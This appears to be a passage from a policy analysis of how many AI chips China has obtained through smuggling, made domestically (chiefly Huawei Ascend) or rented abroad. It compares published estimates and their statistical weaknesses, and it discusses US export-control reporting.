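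A detection rate also works best when there are many cases of similar size, but here one discovery can greatly change the estimate. Before American prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, the same list would have held about 141,000 H100e, half of what it held in April. An estimate that assumed a 25 percent detection rate would therefore have roughly doubled by April, although the number of chips actually smuggled by the end of 2025 had not changed.

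The list could also shrink. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, without saying how many it found. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all of its chips are accounted for, the observed total falls from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. The estimate built on that total would fall less, by roughly 30 percent on the same rough arithmetic, because Epoch AI had already allowed for this possibility.

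Smuggled chips are also discovered late. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips (Nvidia's generation after Hopper) went to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025 but was found in a Shanghai data centre only in November 2026, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports. Smuggling from 2025 is therefore still being discovered, and a list compiled in April 2026 was bound to miss some of it.

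### Counting from the market

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise them, which makes the trade easier to observe than most smuggling. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

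CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. The stock that sellers mentioned averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying the number of listings by these averages gives roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings are likely fake, and the largest sales probably never appear online.

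CNAS turned this evidence into an estimate by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, and Epoch AI adopted the method. For 2024, both assume 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers because journalists counted them less often that year, and it raises the upper limit on sales for the months when H20 exports were banned. It also assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of the chips and adds the rest to account for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The result is a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

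The interval is so wide because the estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of dealers and the number of chips each one sells. The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 dealers and about 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. The lowest values give a total under 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million.

Sales per dealer is the weaker of the two inputs. When CNAS averaged the press reports, it got about 200 chips per dealer per year, the bottom of the range it then used. Seventy dealers at that rate would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of its final estimate. CNAS had a reason to go higher, since journalists had documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. It concedes that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than ordinary ones, but suspects that they miss the most professional operations altogether. Most of the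 total therefore depends on a few large dealers' sales, which nobody has counted.

### Why the blend is close to the higher figure

Epoch AI gives the case-based estimate (530,000) more weight than the market estimate (700,000) because indictments contain specific quantities. The weighted average should therefore be below the midpoint of 615,000, but the published median is 660,000.

The difference arises because Epoch AI averaged the simulations instead of their medians. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values and neither can go below zero, so an extreme draw can raise an average much more than it can lower one. Suppose that each method was equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million. Each method's median is 600,000, but if we average each of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, the median of those averages is 750,000. Epoch AI points out that its procedure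 has this effect and also makes the combined interval narrower than either of the originals.

The narrowing is harder to defend than the shift. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty when their errors are independent, because an overestimate in one then tends to offset an underestimate in the other. But some of the same cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times saw on the market in 2025 came from the Supermicro scheme. Another way to combine the methods would be to choose one at random in each simulation and use its estimate. That would put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, and the top of the interval would be at least seven times the bottom, compared with five and a half times in the published version. The published interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore somewhat too narrow.

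Knowing the overlap would help, because statisticians often estimate the size of a hidden population by compiling two lists and counting how many members appear on both. A large overlap means few members are missing from both lists. Someone could use this method for smuggled chips if they had serial numbers from both ends of the trade. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack found in Shanghai, used serial numbers to trace it to its Malaysian buyer, but press reports about dealers rarely include serial numbers.

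### Three estimates from much the same evidence

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published another estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shortly before Epoch AI's report came out. The table shows the medians and 90 percent intervals that Epoch AI compiled.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
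| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, total | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because the analysts assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers, while CNAS assumes 67 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although many were probably older A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

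The three estimates share methods and evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its method for the resale market from CNAS, including the range for sales per dealer. Both later estimates use the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times's finding that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of chips in three months of 2025, which Quartz summarised in *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Epoch AI also thanks Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the CNAS estimate, and Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk's analyst, for comments on its draft. None of this is improper, and expert review probably improved the work. But if dealers sell far fewer chips than CNAS assumed, all three estimates are too high. The main new evidence is Epoch AI's list of diversion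 cases, which two cases dominate.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that smuggling estimates are fragile. After the Supermicro news broke, it raised the minimum amount of smuggling in its model, which increased its median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. CNAS has revised its estimates by much more. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later median for the same year was eleven times as high.

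CNAS also modeled a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in Asia, buy tens of thousands of chips and send some of them to China. It put only a 20 percent chance on this having been a major route in 2024, alongside the dealers with shell companies. Megaspeed is accused of something very similar, so CNAS may have given too little weight to the largest operations. On the other hand, CNAS acknowledges that it focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

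### Newer evidence

The best independent check comes from trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since an importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring the servers honestly, while an exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to mislabel them. If so, Chinese customs data include some of the trade missing from American data. At the average price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, smuggled through Malaysia alone.

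Part of the gap has innocent explanations. China records imports by country of origin, so if a server is assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China can record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. The trade data still deserve more weight than another simulation, because they don't rely on information from the dealers or the indictments.

Searches of individual records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, that is around 500 chips in total. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are good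 evidence of routes and buyers, but they can't support an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Other recent figures are larger and harder to check. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China, told The Information that she had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into the country. Grunewald repeats the claim but notes that nobody knows how many of these chips are also counted in Megaspeed's purchases. The figure would be more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list and about half of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. American officials think more than 115,000 restricted chips have reached China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg. That number was originally the planned capacity of a group of data centres in western China, so it is a rough minimum.

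The highest figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the total by the rated power of one chip and gets either 1.5 million B200s (a Blackwell chip) or 2.1 million H200s. That would be between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's upper limit.

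But servers also use power for processors, memory and fans. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts with H200s and 14 with B200s, so if SemiAnalysis measured whole servers, the same 1.5 gigawatts comes to between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100e. Its figure may also include most of 2026, whereas Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025, so the two estimates could be compatible. Tom's Hardware adds that, according to SemiAnalysis, the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. Commerce has not published an estimate, but if the report is true, its figure is towards the top of the public range or above it.

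### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia disagrees with all of these estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, he has also insisted that AI servers are too big to smuggle. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China.

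Nvidia has more recently argued that diversion is proportionally small. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it a drop in the bucket compared with the domestic computing power China already has. The spokesperson also said that tens of millions of Nvidia chips are in service in approved countries. If the percentage is a share of those chips, it may not contradict Epoch AI's list of cases, which includes about 157,000 chips, since half a percent of 30 million is 150,000.

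The dispute is over how to interpret the known cases. Nvidia treats the amount in the court cases as the total smuggled, which would be correct only if investigators had found everything. Its percentage also appears to be a share of Nvidia's chips worldwide, and a diversion that is small by that measure can still matter a great deal to China, which can't lawfully buy the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that the known cases are equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China had lawfully imported or made itself. Nvidia has a stronger argument if it means that the larger totals are unproven. After doubtful allegations are discounted, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's case-based estimate is smuggling that nobody has observed.

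### What an official can do with the range

Even at the low end of the interval, 290,000 H100e, smuggled chips provided more processing speed than all the H20s China lawfully imported before the April 2025 ban, which Epoch AI estimates at around 220,000 H100e. The smuggling estimate is therefore precise enough for an official deciding whether smuggling deserves more investigators.

Epoch AI likens its median estimate to the computing power that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. By that comparison, smuggling had given China anywhere from less than half of xAI's computing power to almost two and a half times as much. An official advising on how many H200s to license, or on how far behind Chinese developers are, would give different advice at the two ends of that range. Relying on the median would not solve this, because it depends so heavily on a detection rate borrowed from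 tax evasion. It would be safer to check whether a policy makes sense at both 290,000 and 1.6 million, though the true figure could be outside that interval.

The estimates are not much better at showing whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined speed tripled because smugglers switched to Blackwell chips. But the uncertainty intervals for the two years overlap. The count of known cases is also ambiguous, because a successful investigation adds to it while closing a smuggling route, so a rising count can mean more smuggling or better policing.

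Lawful sales are far easier to count. When Nvidia reported a figure for one quarter's H20 sales in its accounts, the high end of the resulting estimate was only about a fifth above the low end. The visibility argument is therefore right that smuggling is harder for the public to observe than open trade, at least for the quantity and type of chips. It is less clear how much the government can see. ChinaTalk hopes that the government "secretly maintains a credible estimate", but the officials' figure of more than 115,000 chips shows only that they have some evidence of their own.

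Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not fully show how much computing power China can use. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together in one place, and many smuggled chips arrive a few servers at a time. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia will not service them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. None of the three estimates subtracts chips that have broken since entering China. Epoch AI now includes its smuggling estimate in its public data on who owns the world's AI chips, so its total for China has these uncertainties too.

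## How well can the US count the AI chips made in China?

A chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer does not cross a border or appear in an American company's accounts. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, is privately owned and does not publish how many Ascend chips it ships. Outsiders therefore estimate how many chips its suppliers could have supported.

### From wafers to chips

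An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes dies for Huawei on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. To estimate output, an analyst multiplies the number of wafers SMIC starts by the number of dies that fit on each, and then by the yield, which is the share of dies that work. The dies must then be packaged into finished chips, and some chips fail at that stage. Each chip also needs memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data quickly.

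Published figures are enough for a rough calculation. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to a 2026 report on Huawei by Epoch AI. By area, a wafer has room for 106 such dies, but the curved edge costs about 26 of them, which leaves 80. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. That comes to 240,000 wafers a year, or 19.2 million dies before any defects. (They write that this capacity would give millions of dies a month, which can't be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* has several million chips a year.)

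Reported yields for Ascend dies range from 5 to 20 percent, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware considers a yield just under 50 percent. The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80 percent of chips survive packaging.

| Yield | Working dies a year | Finished 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 960,000 | 384,000 |
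| 12.5% | 2.4 million | 960,000 |
| 20% | 3.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 50% | 9.6 million | 3.8 million |

Chip output is proportional to yield, the share of dies that work, so a tenfold disagreement about yield leads to a tenfold disagreement about output. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, which vary with die size. If defects land at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the defect density and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, a 665-square-millimetre die would have a yield of about 18 percent, and a 400-square-millimetre die about 35 percent. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to raise the yield. An analyst who applied the larger die's 18 percent yield to the Ascend 950 would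 underestimate output by about half.

The wafer figure is also uncertain. The 20,000 is what Huawei might need, and nobody outside the two companies knows how many wafers SMIC gives it. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, while the Wall Street Journal reported about 30,000 a month for China in that year. The same lines also make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, so most chips that ship in one year reflect the previous year's capacity.

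A shortage of memory can limit Huawei's output no matter how many dies SMIC makes. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. SMIC could make more dies than that even at a 5 percent yield. For this reason, most of the recent estimates of Huawei's output are in effect estimates of its memory supply.

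### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

The only official American figure, the 200,000 chips for 2025 that Lutnick also gave Congress, is the lowest. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave it on 12 June 2025 at a hearing announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). He said production capacity would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, and warned Congress not to take comfort from the number.

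Three months later, Patel and colleagues called 200,000 far too low and estimated 805,000. Bloomberg reported in the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats these figures. The totals include dies already in stock, as MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* notes, so they don't measure a year's manufacturing.

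IFP collected five estimates for 2025 and gave a range of 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. For 2026, it gave the same range as Feith's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), which was 62,000 to 160,000. SemiAnalysis's estimate was the lowest and Bloomberg's the highest. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300, so its low figure for 2025 equals 200,000 910Cs. Commerce's estimate was therefore probably one of the five.

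In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. The table converts IFP's ranges to 910Cs.

| Source | Date | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million; about 300,000 on Chinese HBM alone |
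| Bloomberg via IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | September 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| IFP | October 2025 | 200,000–730,000 | 310,000–800,000 |
| CFR | December 2025 | 800,000 as an extreme case | 2 million as an extreme case |
| Wall Street Journal via World Journal | July 2026 | about 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

For 2025, the figures near 800,000 are the best supported. CFR had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption and as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher number three months earlier. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is weak support, because Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory. Revenue is a better check. Huawei took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.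 If it sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, nearly that of a B300, which is five times as fast. If it sold 800,000, the average was about $9,400, which is much more plausible.

Commerce may have been measuring something different from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, which count every Ascend that Huawei finished, including those with stockpiled logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If Kessler meant only the chips that China could make without those stocks, 200,000 could have been about right. But he also said that most or all of them would go to companies in China, which sounds like a forecast of total deliveries. Commerce has never published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the government was wrong or only unclear.

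The 2025 forecasts for 2026 now look too low. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e. IFP's range, converted from B300s at nearly four H100s each, is about 240,000 to 600,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis had ruled out a large increase because China would run short of HBM, and it dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, a version of the new chip for the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed, doesn't use HBM, and it expects Huawei to make 750,000 of them in 2026. The rest of its estimate consists of 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. SemiAnalysis's forecast of China's HBM production was therefore roughly right, but its forecast of Huawei's chip output was far too low.

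The 1.5 million figure is a forecast, and much of it is based on Huawei's reported plans. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60 percent in 2026 while the number of chips doubles, which could mean that the chips will be cheaper or that their number will less than double.

Much less is known about other Chinese makers than about Huawei. IFP cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that together they produced half Huawei's volume in 2025, which would put the national total 50 percent above Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has about 80 percent of domestic output, which would put the total only about 25 percent above. Cambricon, the best known of the other makers, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it needs wafers from the same SMIC lines as Huawei.

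### Two surprises

At the end of August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who had made its processor. Within about a week TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, had examined the processor and found that SMIC had made it on a 7-nanometre process. (The number is a label for a manufacturing generation, and lower numbers mean denser circuits.) The October 2022 controls were meant to keep Chinese factories well short of that generation. SMIC had reached it without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China can't buy. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared one of the chip's cores with the same design made on a newer Samsung process and found the two about equal in performance and power use.

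TechInsights had already found the process in July 2022, in a bitcoin-mining chip that had been on sale for about a year. People were surprised in 2023 that SMIC could make enough good chips for a flagship phone, but opening one phone couldn't show how many it could make. That September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale, but Huawei's phones now sell in the tens of millions.

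Another surprise came in October 2024, when TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. It informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. A later teardown also found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

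Huawei had obtained most of the TSMC dies it wanted before anyone noticed. IFP says that Huawei bought more than two million through shell companies and that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion. Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at 2.9 million, enough for up to 1.45 million 910C chips at two dies each. That is more 910Cs than Huawei is thought to have made in all of 2025.

TSMC's records had always included the design and quantity of the dies, but under the wrong customer's name. Once investigators knew the dies were for Huawei, they became one of the better-counted parts of its supply, with estimates between two and three million. Nobody has a comparable record for SMIC. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies, and that forecasts of Chinese production came from models of factory capacity. Public evidence had not yet shown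 that SMIC was making Ascend dies in volume, although Patel and colleagues credited it with enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs.

### What the controls add

A company that applies for a licence to ship chipmaking tools to China has to name the machine and the factory. This should help officials estimate capacity, because nobody can make advanced chips without tools from the United States and its allies, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But licences cover only some of the trade. Feith told the Senate that Japanese and Dutch suppliers keep selling to China, that American firms can ship from offshore, and that dozens of factories reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei are not on the Entity List. Companies can legally ship some machines that can make 7-nanometre chips to certain SMIC sites.

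Toolmakers' public accounts provide some of the missing information. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Epoch AI tracks Besi, a Dutch company whose machines bond dies together, and notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. These figures show that money is going into factories, but not whether a production line is making phone processors or Ascend AI chips.

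The limits on memory exports helped analysts, though BIS probably didn't intend this. BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung sent China seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Patel and colleagues, who put the whole stockpile at 13 million. Lawful supply then stopped, so analysts could treat the stockpile as a fixed quantity that Huawei was using up.

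Epoch AI has estimated how many more chips Huawei could make from its stockpiled memory. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, of which Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80 percent, or 166 million. It estimates that Huawei used about 122 million on the chips it made in late 2024 and 2025, including those that failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Because this remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, it depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share. A 90 percent share would leave enough for about 410,000 chips, and a 70 percent share enough for 150,000. Smuggled memory adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, and calls the result highly speculative.

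The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the TSMC affair with new duties for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which BIS published on 16 January 2025, requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or treats it as authorised, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on what they make for authorised designers. The first was due on 31 May 2025 and covered the end of January to the end of April, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*.

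Designers moved slowly from the provisional list to the approved one, either because they delayed or because BIS did. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the original cutoff as 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would keep its authorised status for only 180 days after it applied for approval. Days before the cutoff, BIS postponed it to 31 December 2026.

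In June 2026 Feith warned of a possible loophole that let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. The November 2026 rule seems aimed at the same problem. According to Morrison Foerster, it gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer, and the options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This should make it harder for a shell company in a third country to order advanced chips, provided that the foundry correctly identifies its parent. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies in 2025, which would mean that foundries have missed such customers before.

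These reports give BIS customer names and regular figures for foreign foundries, which it did not have when TSMC was making dies for Sophgo. But SMIC does not file them. If the rule works, Chinese designers who fail the checks will take their orders to SMIC, and BIS will no longer see those orders.

### What happens as China replaces foreign suppliers

The methods described so far depend on foreign companies. Analysts could count TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory because both companies keep records and answer to governments that cooperate with Washington, and because Samsung reports its trade to an open customs service. Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of stockpiled memory in 2026.

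Chinese HBM is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures but treats each one as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. When capacity grows this fast, an error of a few months in the start date affects the estimate as much as a large error in yield.

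Logic chip production is also moving away from SMIC, the company outsiders know best. SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and reports its total capacity, though not how much of it makes 7-nanometre chips. Huawei is building its own network of factories, and Patel and colleagues write that their combined output could exceed SMIC's within a year or so. Huawei has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. When a Chinese factory buys from SiCarrier, the purchase doesn't require an American licence or appear in a Dutch or Japanese company's accounts.

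SMIC still depends on imported lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030. For now, foreign toolmakers can estimate roughly how much advanced chipmaking capacity China could have, but not what it produces.

### Are domestic chips harder to see than imported ones?

Information about which types of AI chips China makes is fairly open. In September 2025, Huawei abandoned its usual secrecy and announced its Ascend plans through 2028. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that a year later the company brought some of the dates forward and admitted that it could not meet demand. Anyone who obtains a chip can check Huawei's claims by taking it apart. A teardown reveals the size of the dies, who made them and what memory they use, which are several of the inputs an estimate needs.

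Examining a chip can't reveal the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and experts who start from the same hardware disagree about it. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and concluded that yields would be too low for large AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using that process for the Ascend 950 and has made it workable with smaller dies. Unless Huawei is accepting very high costs, one of them is badly wrong about how many working chips a wafer can produce.

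Surveys of market share are little help in counting chips. The Financial Times reported that Huawei was on course for the largest share of China's AI chip market in 2026. Converting that share into a number of chips requires knowing the size of the market, which in China includes smuggled chips. The figure may also be a share of spending, which depends on prices that Huawei doesn't publish. The companies that compile such figures usually rely on what sellers and buyers tell them, and Huawei has reasons to overstate its supply when talking to Chinese customers and understate it when talking to US officials.

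Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ by a factor of four, from 200,000 to 805,000. Estimates of Nvidia's lawful H20 sales differ by a much smaller factor, and estimates of smuggled chips by a slightly larger one. The estimates of Huawei's output from 2026 are closer together, partly because they share sources. Domestic chips are therefore harder to count than lawful imports, but not clearly harder to count than smuggled chips.

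The government may have a bigger advantage over the public in counting chips made in China than in counting smuggled ones. Smuggled servers can go to any warehouse in several countries, but advanced chips come from a few large factories at fixed sites. SemiAnalysis mapped Huawei's network of factories from outside. An intelligence agency could also watch deliveries to them, or find someone inside who knows the yield. The Commerce Department's June 2025 figure is the only public evidence of what the government knew, and it doesn't suggest that the government had a secret count better than SemiAnalysis's.

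The share of chips that nobody outside China can count is likely to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM will rise from around 120,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to about a million in 2028. If SMIC or Huawei also makes the logic dies, no foreign company will have a sales record for either main part of those chips.

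## What is known about the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad?

When a Chinese company rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, the chip is easy to count because Nvidia or a server maker has recorded its sale. The seller's accounts don't show who is using it. Outsiders can therefore make a fair estimate of how many AI chips South-East Asia has, but they know much less about how many of those chips Chinese companies use.

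### How renting works

A developer that rents compute sends its programs and data to a data centre over a network, runs them on someone else's chips and downloads the results, such as a trained model. A cloud company usually owns the chips and rents them out by the hour or under contracts lasting several years. It may also own the building, or it may rent space for its servers from a colocation operator, which supplies electricity and cooling.

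Some Chinese customers carry their data abroad in person. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI developer had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They took about 80 terabytes of training data to a data centre where their employer was renting around 300 Nvidia servers. The employer had signed up through a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent, so the customer's name did not reveal that it was Chinese.

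The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly extend to renting. BIS's advice on cloud services also suggested that renting was not covered, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips they could not buy.

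BIS now disputes part of that reading. In November 2026 it said that the 2023 control had always applied if a Chinese company was the buyer, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure." Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. If companies take the advice, BIS will learn about old contracts that nobody had to report when they were signed, but a company that thinks its contract was lawful has little reason to report a violation.

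### How much do Chinese firms rent?

The best-known figure, reported by The Korea Times, is S&P Global's finding that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Capacity normally means electrical power, so the figure doesn't show how many chips these companies rent. Estimating that would require knowing Johor's total capacity, how much of the leased capacity is in use, and how much of the power goes to AI chips rather than ordinary servers.

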